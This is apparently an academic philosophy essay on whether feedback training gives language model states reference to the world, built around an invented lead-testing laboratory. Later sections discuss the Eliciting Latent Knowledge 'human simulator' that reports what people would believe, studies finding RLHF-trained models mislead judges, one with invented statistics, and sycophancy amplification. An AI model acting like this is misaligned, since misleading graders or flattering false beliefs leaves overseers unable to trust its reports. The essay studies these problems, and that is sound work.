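- $y_w$ is the answer that the judge preferred, and $y_l$ is the one the judge rejected (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). Suppose they are "The sample contains lead" and "The sample contains no lead".
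- $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to request $x$. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given everything before it.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this tuning began. Engineers call the copy the reference model, which has nothing to do with reference in the philosophers' sense.
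- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developers choose. The larger it is, the less the model has to depart from the frozen copy to bring the loss down.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the square bracket is 0. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 1/2, the loss is $-\log(1/2) = \ln 2$, or about 0.693. The loss is the same for every comparison, whatever the answers are and whichever one the judge preferred.

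Suppose the frozen copy gives "contains lead" a probability of 0.2 and "contains no lead" a probability of 0.4, and that after some training the model gives them 0.3 and 0.2. (Real answers have much smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) The first fraction is 1.5 and the second is 0.5, so the bracket is $\ln 1.5 - \ln 0.5 = \ln 3$, about 1.10. With $\beta = 1$ for simplicity, $\sigma$ gives 0.75 and the loss falls to about 0.288. If the judge had preferred the other answer, the same change would have made the bracket $-\ln 3$ and raised the loss to about 1.386, so training would have pushed the model in the opposite direction.

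The formula contains only strings and the probabilities that two versions of a model give them, with no term for the water, the metal or truth. The readings in $x$ come from the water, but they enter the formula in the same way whichever answer is right. The water affects which answer counts as a *success* only through the judge's decision about which to label $y_w$. A judge who has tested the water and a judge who tosses a coin produce the same adjustment if they choose the same answer, so the formula leaves open whether the feedback ties the model's states to the truth or to the judge's approval.

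A single comparison couldn't give any state the function of tracking lead, because the model could reduce the loss by becoming more likely to write "lead" every time. Suppose instead that the laboratory collects a hundred comparisons, half from contaminated water and half from clean, and that the judges are always right. A model that became more likely to write "lead" regardless of the readings would do better on the contaminated half and worse on the clean half. With the numbers above, its average loss would rise from 0.693 to about 0.837. Any uniform shift, in either direction, raises the average loss because the loss rises more on one half than it falls on the other.

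To get its loss below 0.693, the model has to use the readings to vary its answers according to which samples contain lead. Unless it memorizes the individual samples, it needs an internal state that carries this information. Training then strengthens or keeps that state because it carries the information, as the third step requires. If the model is later given a clean sample whose readings resemble those of lead, and the same state makes it write "lead", then according to the theory it has made a mistake about lead.

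### How much prediction can do alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière have changed their account of where such functions come from. The first version of their paper, from April 2023, relied mainly on RLHF. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) noted that this version also accepted that some models could have grounding in limited domains without RLHF. Grindrod lists three routes in that version. The first was fine-tuning on human feedback, and the second was in-context learning, where worked examples in a prompt show the model what counts as a correct answer. The third was prediction in narrow domains such as games, since GPT-4 could play tic-tac-toe without anyone explaining the rules.

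The 2025 revision has two arguments, one from post-training and one from pre-training. The argument from post-training now covers preference tuning in general, including DPO. In-context learning no longer appears as a source of grounding. This seems right, because examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so no state persists in the model as a result of having helped with them. The abstract of Coelho Mollo and Millière's first version singled out RLHF, but the abstract of the journal version, published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026, doesn't mention it. In a blog post the same year, they call the argument from fine-tuning their "most straightforward" and put forward the one from pre-training "more tentatively".

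The argument from pre-training is that training a model to predict text sometimes selects for internal states that track something beyond the text, because tracking it is the most efficient way to predict. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on transcripts of Othello games. Each transcript lists the squares played, such as D3 or C5, in order. Players put black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. The transcripts don't include the discs' colors, but a model that kept track of them could work out which moves were legal.

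Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves almost without error. Researchers found that they could read the positions and colors of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to match a board with one disc's color switched, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. The model was evidently using these internal states to predict moves, so Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that training kept those states because they tracked the board.

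It matters here that the states help the model predict as well as resemble the board. Other research has found that as language models and vision models get larger, they arrange their vectors in increasingly similar patterns, even though the vision models were trained only on images. Coelho Mollo and Millière refuse to infer reference from such matches, because some mapping exists between almost any two sets of things.

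Grindrod rejects the argument from pre-training, and cites Patrick Butlin, who reached a similar conclusion in 2021 but has since changed position. Grindrod's artificial language, whose words stand for nothing, shows that success at prediction doesn't *guarantee* states with functions that involve the world. But Othello transcripts differ from that language because a game produced each of them, and keeping track of the game helps predict the next move.

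The argument is limited, however, because the board differs from the water. The moves so far and the rules completely determine the position, so a model can work it out from the text. In many cases there was never a physical board, because a computer generated the games. A model can't work out what was in the pipes from the words "tests of the old pipes found high levels of". Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think prediction is most likely to be enough in formally constrained domains, and water analysis is not one of them.

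Learning to predict text could still help give the word "lead" reference. Suppose the training text includes thousands of laboratory reports in which a chemist's conclusion follows the raw readings. A model that predicts the conclusions well probably has a state that depends on whether the readings indicate lead, and pre-training keeps that state because it improves prediction. If nearly all the chemists are right, accuracy tuning would have selected much the same state. But if they regularly mistake some harmless compound for lead, pre-training rewards the model for repeating a mistake that accurate feedback would penalize.

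A pre-trained model also has to continue novels, advertisements and lies. Even if it has a state that tracks lead, prediction rewards it for writing "the water is perfectly safe" when the speaker is a dishonest factory owner. Tuning for accuracy rewards the model for using that state to answer questions. So even if Othello-GPT shows that prediction can produce states about the world, post-training might still be what gives the model's *answers* the function of being true. This claim is weaker than the original, but closer to what an overseer wants to know, because the overseer reads the answers, not the states.

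### Identical models with different histories

Selected-effects theories make meaning depend on the past, so two identical things can differ in what they represent. In 1987, Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and happening to produce an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and greets Davidson's friends. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider Swamp LLM, whose parameters match those of a working chatbot by chance. Given the laboratory's readings, it would write "the sample contains lead" whenever the chatbot would. But nothing selected its states for anything, so on these theories they have no functions and represent nothing.

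Swamp LLM is not much of a problem for the argument. It has no connection to human text either, so its words also fail to refer on accounts where a model's words inherit their reference from people. Anyone who thinks that ant trails spelling "Peano" don't refer to Peano already accepts that the shape of a word can appear without the kind of history that would make it refer. And according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists generally accept that exact physical replicas can differ in what their mental states are about.

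In a harder case, Lucky Pre-Training, a model goes through ordinary pre-training and, by luck, ends up with exactly the parameters that preference tuning would have given it. Unlike Swamp LLM, this model learned from human text, so its words are as well connected to human usage as any model's. Its states also carry the same information as those of a tuned model. It lacks only a period of selection for accuracy. If the argument from post-training fully explained what a model's states represent, the tuned model's state would represent lead and the lucky model's identical state would not.

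Twin Earth shows that identical speakers can refer to different things, but those speakers are surrounded by different liquids. The lucky model and the tuned model have the same lead in their surroundings and may have read the same books. They differ only in which procedure produced their numbers. A defender can reply that a thing's function depends on how it came about, since a stone that happens to be shaped like an axe head was not made for chopping. Another reply is that prediction may have given the lucky model's states the same functions, but this works only in domains where the argument from pre-training works.

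A more awkward variation on the case is one where developers put the lucky model through RLHF, but its answers already earn the highest possible ratings, so the procedure changes nothing. It is unclear whether the model's states then acquire a function. Biologists count it as selection when evolution keeps removing harmful mutations from a trait that has stopped changing, but this training run produced no worse variants to remove. If the states do acquire a function, they come to represent lead even though nothing in the model changed. If they don't, training can fail to ground a model because its answers are already too good. The case is far-fetched, but developers do give models feedback on things they already do well.

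None of this affects how well the models perform, because Swamp LLM, the lucky model and the tuned model would give the same answers about the same samples.

### Whether fine-tuning is too marginal

Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning could determine whether a model represents things. Pre-training uses most of the computing power, time and money, and Grindrod credits it with nearly everything that makes language models impressive. In 2020, GPT-3 beat the best previous results on a range of language tasks without fine-tuning, including those of fine-tuned models. Lederman and Mahowald likewise observe that models without RLHF already produce text that seems meaningful. People started asking whether models mean anything because the models had become so capable, and Grindrod thinks the answer therefore shouldn't depend on a relatively minor procedure that had been available for some time.

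Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and meaning are different things. Many simple organisms have states that represent something, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any such states. Preference tuning might hardly improve a model's performance and still introduce a new standard of correctness that depends on the world.

The reply works because a question can be answered by something other than what prompted it. A forged banknote may be as well printed as a real one, but the real one is money because of a fairly minor fact about who issued it. The objection's premise has also become less plausible, since Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

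The amount of fine-tuning still matters in another way, because functions belong to particular states, and a state gets one only if training kept it for the right reason. Suppose the judges compared thousands of answers about history and medicine and none about metals. Then the feedback had no chance to keep a lead-tracking state because it tracked lead. It might have strengthened something more general, such as a tendency to answer from stored information rather than from what sounds plausible. It is unclear whether that would give the lead-tracking state a function of its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière's simple case doesn't settle this, because its judges rank answers for accuracy in general. A small amount of tuning may therefore ground some of a model's states, but not all of them.

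### Interpretation in place of history

Another way to avoid the odd verdict about the lucky model is to deny that history fixes reference at all. Davidson and David Lewis both approached meaning by asking how an interpreter could work out what a stranger believes, wants and means from what the stranger says and does in a given setting. Very roughly, the stranger's word "lead" refers to lead if that reading belongs to the overall interpretation that makes the best sense of the stranger. A version of this view that considers only present behavior gives Swamp LLM, the lucky model and the tuned model the same interpretation. A record of how developers trained a model might help an interpreter guess how it will behave, but it wouldn't help give the model's words their meaning.

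Davidson, who developed one of the best-known interpretation-based theories, also thought that history was necessary. He thought Swampman's words would mean nothing, because Swampman had never learned them in a setting that could have given them a meaning.

The view also has difficulty with systematic mistakes. Suppose the laboratory's model writes "lead" for every sample that contains either lead or cadmium. An interpreter who tries to make the model right as often as possible will conclude that its word means "lead or cadmium", and on that reading the model has made no mistakes. Someone who knows that developers tuned the model on accurate judgments about lead can say that the model is supposed to track lead and does it badly. Lewis's reply to cases like this was that some interpretations are better because they assign words to more natural categories, and lead is a more natural category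 than lead-or-cadmium. An interpreter could also consider that the model is writing in English.

It is also unclear how well language models' behavior supports an interpretation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine models' internal representations and their dispositions to act. They consider the dispositions under both interpretationism and its rival, representationalism, which holds that having a belief requires the right internal representations. They find the evidence about the dispositions inconclusive. An interpreter needs fairly steady behavior, and a model's behavior is less steady when its answers change with the wording of the question.

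Post-training could matter here even if a model's history doesn't. After pre-training alone, a model will continue one document as a careful chemist and the next as the dishonest factory owner, so no single set of beliefs fits everything it writes. After post-training, it answers most questions in much the same voice, and if post-training went well, it reports lead mostly when lead is present. An interpreter then has good reason to read "the sample contains lead" as a claim about the metal, and would have the same reason if the model behaved this way by luck.

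## What the feedback links words to: the thing or the grader's approval

Even if the argument from post-training succeeds, and feedback gives one of the model's internal states the function of carrying information, we still need to know what that state is about. When the laboratory's model writes "the sample contains lead", the state behind the word "lead" might be about lead, whatever graders take to be lead, or the kind of answer that graders approve. These usually occur together during training, so a state that carries information about one also carries information about the others. Philosophers have argued about the same problem in animals since the 1980s.

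### The frog and the bacterium

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark moving things, which in its natural surroundings are often flies, and therefore food. A state in the frog's visual system triggers the tongue, and Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, lists what that state could be about: a small dark moving thing, a fly, or frog food. The difficulty of choosing among these is called the *indeterminacy problem*, and the choice determines when the frog is mistaken. When the frog snaps at a passing BB pellet, the state is wrong if it is about flies or food, but right if it is about small dark moving things.

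Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether a frog's perception represents flies or small dark moving things if the two always occur together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a sound. This reply rules out side effects, but it doesn't resolve the frog's case, because detecting something small and dark and swallowing something nutritious both helped, and the frog did the second by doing the first. Karen Neander compares a gene that alters an antelope's hemoglobin. The antelope's blood then takes up more oxygen, which lets it live on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Every step helped the gene to spread, and it is hard to say which one is the gene's function.

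Fred Dretske raised a related problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets steer them along the local magnetic field, which leads down to the oxygen-poor sediment where they can live. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The bacteria seem to have made a mistake about oxygen, unless the pull of their own magnets represents only the direction of the local field, which did point that way. The pull could represent something near, the field acting on the magnets, or something distant, the oxygen-poor sediment. People evidently represent distant things, since someone who sees a chair across the room tries to sit on the chair, not on the light it reflects.

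The model's internal state could refer to one of its causes or one of its effects. Lead in the water produces a pattern in the instrument readings, the readings enter the prompt as tokens, and the tokens produce the state. The pattern is therefore a closer cause than the lead. The state then leads to the answer, the grader's impression of the answer, and the grader's approval. Approval is the model's equivalent of the frog's meal, since training keeps whatever leads to it.

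### A thousand invented comparisons

Feedback could favor one candidate over another, as in this invented example. Suppose the laboratory's graders look at a printout of the readings and rely mostly on one peak, which usually means lead. For each of 1,000 samples, they choose between the answers "contains lead" and "contains no lead". In 900 samples the peak is a reliable sign, so the true answer also looks true, and the graders always choose it. In the other 100, a harmless compound has produced the peak or something in the water has hidden it, so the false answer looks true. Less obvious details in the readings show which answer is true, but the graders often miss them, choosing the answer that looks true 80 times and the true answer 20 times.

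One possible state uses those details to track lead, and another tracks only the peak. Each state's score is the number of comparisons in which the graders choose the answer it favors. The lead-tracking state scores 900 + 20 = 920, and the peak-tracking state scores 900 + 80 = 980. The laboratory then gives its graders an assay, a separate chemical test for lead. They now choose the true answer in 95 of the 100 misleading cases, so the lead-tracking state scores 995 and the peak-tracking state scores 905.

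| What the state tracks | Wins with unaided graders | Wins with an assay |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 920 | 995 |
| The peak | 980 | 905 |
| The graders' choice | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The unaided graders are right about 92% of the samples, yet their feedback favors the state that tracks the peak. The 900 easy samples can't distinguish the two states, so the result depends on how often graders choose the true answer in the 100 misleading cases. If that fraction is $p$, the lead-tracking state wins $900 + 100p$ comparisons and the peak-tracking state wins $900 + 100(1-p)$. The lead-tracking state therefore wins more only if $p$ is more than one half. The misleading cases that graders get wrong are *divergence cases*, in which the true answer and the approved answer differ. The unaided graders produce 80 of them, and the graders with an assay produce 5.

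A state that tracked the graders' choice would do best, but the model can have such a state only if something in its input predicts that choice. If the last five errors are clerical mistakes that nothing in the input predicts, the model can do no better than track lead. If the graders ignore the assay whenever the water comes from a famous spring, the model could learn to ignore it in those cases too.

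The scores show which way the feedback pushes, but they don't guarantee which state training will strengthen. The model already has some states from pre-training, and one that tracks lead might be easier to build on than one that tracks the peak.

### Four ways to choose

Ruth Millikan looks at the needs of a signal's *consumer*, which is whatever uses the signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped past beavers when there was danger, so the splash means danger. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. That system helped frogs survive only when it caught food, so the state that guides it is about frog food. By the same reasoning, the bacterium's magnet is about the direction of less oxygen, and the bar magnet makes it misrepresent that direction.

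How this applies to the model depends on who the consumer is. An overseer who reads the report relies on there being lead in the water, so if the overseer is the consumer, the report is about lead, whoever graded the training. But Millikan's consumers help explain why the signal exists, and this overseer arrives after training has finished. During training, the consumer was the rest of the network, which used the state to choose an answer, and training kept this arrangement when the answer won. With unaided graders, 80 of the peak-tracking state's 980 wins were for false answers, so winning always required approval but did not require lead to be where the answer put it. Millikan's theory gives the frog's signal a content that matters to the frog's survival, and by the same logic it seems to give the model's state the content "an answer that graders will approve".

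Calling approval a background condition, as Millikan might, doesn't rule it out as what the word is about, because whether graders would approve the answer "lead" changes from sample to sample. Background conditions, such as the oxygen and gravity a frog needs to catch flies, stay the same whatever the frog's state indicates, so the state isn't about them.

Neander looks instead at what the *producer* of the state responds to. Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called kimu shows the difference. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that the state means roughly "fewer snorf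 this way". Pietroski thinks this can't be right, because if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would go and join them. Neander's theory implies that the state is about red, because red triggers it and the mechanism was never sensitive to snorf.

This theory rules out approval as what the model's state is about, because approval comes after the answer and can't have triggered the state. Lead and the peak both remain candidates, since lead usually causes the peak. To choose between a near cause and a distant one, Neander asks whether selection favored responding to one as a means of responding to the other. A frog's eye responds to light reflected from a fly as a means of responding to the fly, not the other way around. When graders had an assay, responding to signs in the readings was rewarded because it was a way of responding to lead, so the state is about lead.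 When they had no assay, responding to the peak was rewarded in 80 of the 100 cases where the peak was misleading. It was hardly a means of detecting lead in those cases, so the peak is the better candidate.

These verdicts seem sensible, but Neander developed the theory for simple perception, and applying it to a language model is a stretch. Several critics also think the means-and-ends rule fails to rule out still nearer causes as the content, such as the pattern of light on the frog's retina. In the model, these would include the string of digits in the prompt.

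Nicholas Shea looks for the correlation that best explains the system's success at its task. In the example, training reinforces the task of giving answers that win the graders' approval. With unaided graders, the state's correlation with the peak explains the system's success, and lead matters mainly because it usually produces a peak. With the assay, the state's correlation with lead explains the success. Shea's approach therefore gives the same results as Neander's for both sets of graders, though his depends on what made the answers succeed and hers on what triggered the state. It also gives a reason to exclude approval, because approval is the success to be explained here and cannot explain itself.

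Dretske proposed that a creature represents a distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because no fixed list of nearer signs will then cover all the ways it can do so. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, and by then the list is complete. The objection applies even more clearly to a model whose training has ended. Varied feedback could still help. If graders relied on printouts for some samples, assays for others, and blood tests of the people who drank the water for others, the nearer signs would form a long, miscellaneous list, and lead would be the obvious thing they had in common.

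### Whether anyone has to choose

In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière say they think worries about determinate content are misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations rather than metaphysics. This is reasonable for the frog. A biologist explaining how frogs feed has to mention both the small dark thing and the food, but doesn't need to decide which of them the frog's state is about.

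The choice matters more in the invented example. Suppose a model tuned by the unaided graders writes "lead" about clean water that happens to show the peak. It has either made a mistake about lead or correctly responded to the peak. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that representations must be capable of being wrong, so they need a way to tell which happened. Their description of the tuned states fits both, because the states track whatever in the world lets the model "satisfy human preferences for truthfulness", and an answer that only looks true can satisfy a person who prefers the truth. The judges in their simple case consider only truth, but that doesn't settle the question, because the unaided graders also consider only truth and still choose the wrong answer 80 times.

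Bergman gives a fuller defense of leaving the question open. On this view, some states have several candidate contents, and there is no fact about which one is correct. Philosophers can't agree on what a successful theory *should* say about the frog, and Bergman argues that the best explanation is that the content of the frog's state is indeterminate. Shea and others had suggested something similar without arguing for it at length. Bergman compares such states to vague words like "bald", which are meaningful despite their unclear boundaries. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, still thinks that indeterminacy is acceptable, but concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon.

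The indeterminacy has limits. The frog's state may be about food or about small dark things, but it isn't about the moon, and the model's state might be about lead or about the peak, but it isn't about tin. Bergman reports Manolo Martínez's observation that a state is more likely to be true if we give it a near content, such as the peak, and more valuable when true if we give it a distant one, such as lead. In the example, the peak-tracking state is right about the peak in all 1,000 samples but right about lead in only 900. Interpreting the state as being about the peak therefore makes the model more accurate but its reports less useful. An overseer who learns that there is lead in the water knows to warn people, but one who learns that there is a peak knows only what the printout looks like.

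If Bergman's view applies to the model, a "lead" report is true on both readings when lead and the peak are both present. When the peak appears in water without lead, there may be no fact about whether the state behind the report was mistaken, though there is still a fact about whether the water contains lead. Bergman also argues that indeterminacy in simple states needn't spread to states that take part in inferences, such as human beliefs. Something similar may be true of models. If the model used the same state to calculate a safe dose and to recommend replacing the pipes, "lead" would make better sense of those uses than "peak".

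### Views on which the model is about text

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate text, not the world. Ruyant treats it as a model in the scientist's sense, like a city map or the equations for a pendulum, except that its makers decide what text is appropriate. On this view, if someone enters "Venus is a" and the model continues with "planet", the output represents an English word, not a kind of astronomical object. Likewise, "the sample contains lead" represents a sentence that a suitable assistant might write. A conversation with a chatbot is a fiction that the user imagines with the model's help, although a person can turn the text into a real report by adopting it.

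Ruyant argues that norms of use determine what such a tool represents. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon whatever they intend. A language model's makers set these norms. They filter the training text, removing insults and judging quality by similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and later use human feedback to establish what a good answer is. Ruyant adds that the makers train these systems on texts, not on data taken directly from the world, and call them models of *language*, and that many tokens don't stand for anything.

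The point about tokens resembles Baggio and Murphy's objection about "lessness" and is weak for the same reason. The appeal to norms could also count against Ruyant's conclusion. Suppose the laboratory tunes its model against assays, and a regulator approves it for testing water. If makers, institutions and established practice set the norms, then using the model's outputs to learn about water seems appropriate. Ruyant would say this encourages misuse, given how developers build and describe these systems. But it isn't clear why the name "language model" should matter more than the standard the laboratory enforces.

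In the invented example, Ruyant would presumably say that the model represents appropriate answers with either set of graders, and that the assay changes only which answers are appropriate. Even if that is true of the model as a whole, the model could still contain a state about lead. If an appropriate answer has to be true, a good model of appropriate answers about water needs to track what is in the water.

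Fintan Mallory's views are close to Ruyant's. As Ruyant describes them, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has a meaning within a fiction, so people can talk to chatbots without being deluded. Mallory also holds that word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words, describe the contexts in which those words occur. The vector for "lead" would then be about the words that usually appear near it, such as "pipes", "paint" and "toxic", and not about the metal. This is plausible for a vector learned by predicting text, but less so for a state that training kept because it distinguishes contaminated samples from clean ones. Two prompts can contain the same words and differ only in the instrument readings, and the contexts in which "lead" occurs in ordinary text don't determine which sample contains the metal.

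### Letting the makers and the language decide

Patrick Butlin's 2021 account suggests how a model's concept could be about lead even if its graders were often wrong. Butlin starts from the function of the whole system. GPT-3's function was to continue text, so he thought it needed to represent only words. But a medical chatbot's function is to diagnose people, and it succeeds only if they have the conditions it diagnoses. It therefore has a use for internal states that represent rashes and headaches, even though it receives only text.

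For Butlin, a machine's function is what its makers intended it to do, provided that the intention guided how they built or modified it. A use that someone finds for it later doesn't count. In the example, the laboratory wanted a lead detector and organized the tuning for that purpose. So for Butlin, the model's function is to detect lead, and the graders rewarded it for doing that badly in 80 cases. On the selection-based theories, the rewards fix the function, and the model did exactly what training selected it to do.

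Butlin then appeals to *social externalism*, which extends Putnam's point about "aluminum" from words to concepts: what a person's concept is about depends partly on what the associated word means in their community. Butlin considers three explanations of how people come to share concepts in this way:

- They defer to experts and change how they use a word when corrected.
- They take it for granted that their concept and the public word are about the same thing.
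- They use other people's reports to keep track of things, as someone who can't recognize a curlew's call might rely on a friend who can.

Butlin argues that a chatbot could share concepts in any of these ways. For example, a chatbot that called a marker-pen drawing on someone's skin a "tattoo" could change how it used the word after the user corrected it. On this account, the laboratory's model might have a concept of lead because it uses the English word "lead" and accepts correction from people who know more chemistry.

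Suppose someone showed the model that the unaided graders tuned an assay result and explained that a harmless compound had produced the peak. If the model would then stop calling such samples contaminated, it defers to chemists, and its earlier false reports were mistakes about lead. If it would keep writing "lead" whenever it detects the peak, deference can't explain how its concept could be about the metal. The original 1,000 comparisons don't show which it would do, because none included a correction.

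### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety researchers have run into a similar problem in practical work. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera but leave the picture looking fine. To predict the picture correctly, the predictor presumably has to take these changes into account, so in some sense it "knows" about them. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

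Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. Both give the same answers and get the same score if people label every training case correctly, but if people make mistakes, the human simulator copies them and scores better. If the system later tampers with the camera in a way that no person would notice, the direct translator reports the tampering, while the human simulator says that the diamond is safe.

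The two reporters correspond to the lead-tracking and peak-tracking states. On the 900 easy samples the two states score the same, and the unaided graders' mistakes favor the one that tracks appearances. The obvious remedy in both cases is to improve the labels. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label what really happened. Much like the assay, these labels would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. They would not penalize one that simulates an observer thorough enough to check for every trick a human operator could think of, though that reporter would still miss tricks that depend on physics no human understands.

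The assay has the same limitation. It favors a state that tracks lead over one that tracks the peak, but a state that tracked what a grader with an assay would say would do at least as well as one that tracked lead. If the assay missed an unusual lead compound, the feedback would favor a state that missed it too. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data can't solve their problem in the worst case, and look for other ways to make training prefer the direct translator.

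The parallel doesn't extend to what the model's states are about. Christiano and colleagues count a case as a failure only if the model understands the question and gives a clearly wrong answer that it knows is wrong. They assume that the question is about a diamond and that the model has knowledge about the diamond to report. The indeterminacy problem is the earlier question of whether the model has any state with that content. If the laboratory's model has only a state about the peak, it isn't withholding anything about lead when it reports lead in clean water. Solving the indeterminacy problem wouldn't guarantee an honest reporter, since a human simulator could use "diamond" to refer to diamonds and still give false answers about them.

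The two problems also call for different evidence. In principle, developers could tell the two reporters apart by finding a situation where they answer differently and checking what is in the vault. But biologists might know everything a frog does and everything that happens in its brain, and still disagree about whether it is looking for flies.

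## Reading the training record: what each kind of feedback selects for

On the selection-based theories, what a model's internal state is about depends on why training kept it, so an auditor has to look at how developers trained the model as well as at the finished product. For each stage of training, the auditor can ask four questions:

1. Who or what graded the answers?
2. What evidence did the grader have about whether an answer was true?
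3. How often did the truth and the grader's approval come apart?
4. Did the feedback change the model's weights (another word for its parameters)?

The answers support a verdict only about the kinds of case the graders saw. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a footnote that their argument holds for domains where preference tuning emphasized factual accuracy, so an auditor asking about "lead" needs answers about water samples, or at least about chemistry. The graders' overall accuracy isn't enough either, because in the example of 1,000 comparisons, the unaided graders judged 92% of the samples correctly and still favored a state that tracked the peak.

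### Instruction tuning

In instruction tuning, nobody grades the model's own answers. The people who wrote the sample responses come closest to being graders, so we need to ask what evidence they had. If chemists wrote the responses after running an assay, a model that matches them gets the lead right, but if the chemists only glanced at a printout, the model also learns to repeat their misreadings.

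Coelho Mollo and Millière think that instruction tuning alone could give a model's states functions that involve the world, because a model often has to track how things are to carry out an instruction well. But this kind of training measures how well the model matches a text, not whether it is right. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that nearly always writes "idk, probably Paris?" is right, but it scores very badly if the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many wordings and many places, including Antarctica, will probably score better. The example concerns pre-training, but instruction tuning normally uses the same measure.

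Another model can also write the responses used for imitation training. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to imitate responses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 6,000 prompts. The model's average on three chat benchmarks rose from 10.1 to 19.4, while its score on PopQA, a test of little-known facts, fell from 36.4 to 32.5. They then applied reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on human preferences. The chat average rose to 44.0, and the PopQA score recovered slightly to 34.0. Someone who compared only the first and last models would wrongly attribute the loss of factual recall to human preferences, because it happened during imitation.

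The second stage also fits a prediction in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that preference feedback should improve how well a model converses before it makes the model's answers depend more on the facts. But a test of obscure facts measures that dependence only roughly.

### Human preferences

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models more accurate or only more convincing. In a reading task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the story in front of them and three minutes per question. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. After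 RLHF, the judges approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. The judges also made more mistakes:

| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
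| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree.

These judges came in after training. During training, reward models graded the reading task, so the audit has to cover what evidence those models had. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, never the story. The model in training saw only the opening of each story, and for 86–88% of the questions that opening didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Even before RLHF, the model chose answer B 88.5% of the time.

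Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using the newer Llama 3.1 and showing the whole story to both the model and its grader. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they didn't see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the part with human judges. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full story either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help.

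This weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF but makes it a good illustration of why the grader's evidence matters. A grader that can't see the story can favor true answers only if they happen to come with better-sounding arguments. The laboratory would be in the same position if its graders read the model's reasoning about a sample but not the readings. Such training is unlikely to select a state because it tracks lead. Whether it also makes the model a skilled persuader seems to depend on the details. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness, its accuracy improved, and people's approval of its wrong answers rose much less.

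Graders who can see the evidence may still prefer an answer for some other reason, such as politeness. Suppose a homeowner writes, "I'm sure there's no lead in this, but here are the readings", and the readings show lead. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to go along with a false belief like this. In an idealized version of RLHF, the trained model gives answer $y$ to request $x$ with probability

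$$\pi_k(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z_k(x)}$$

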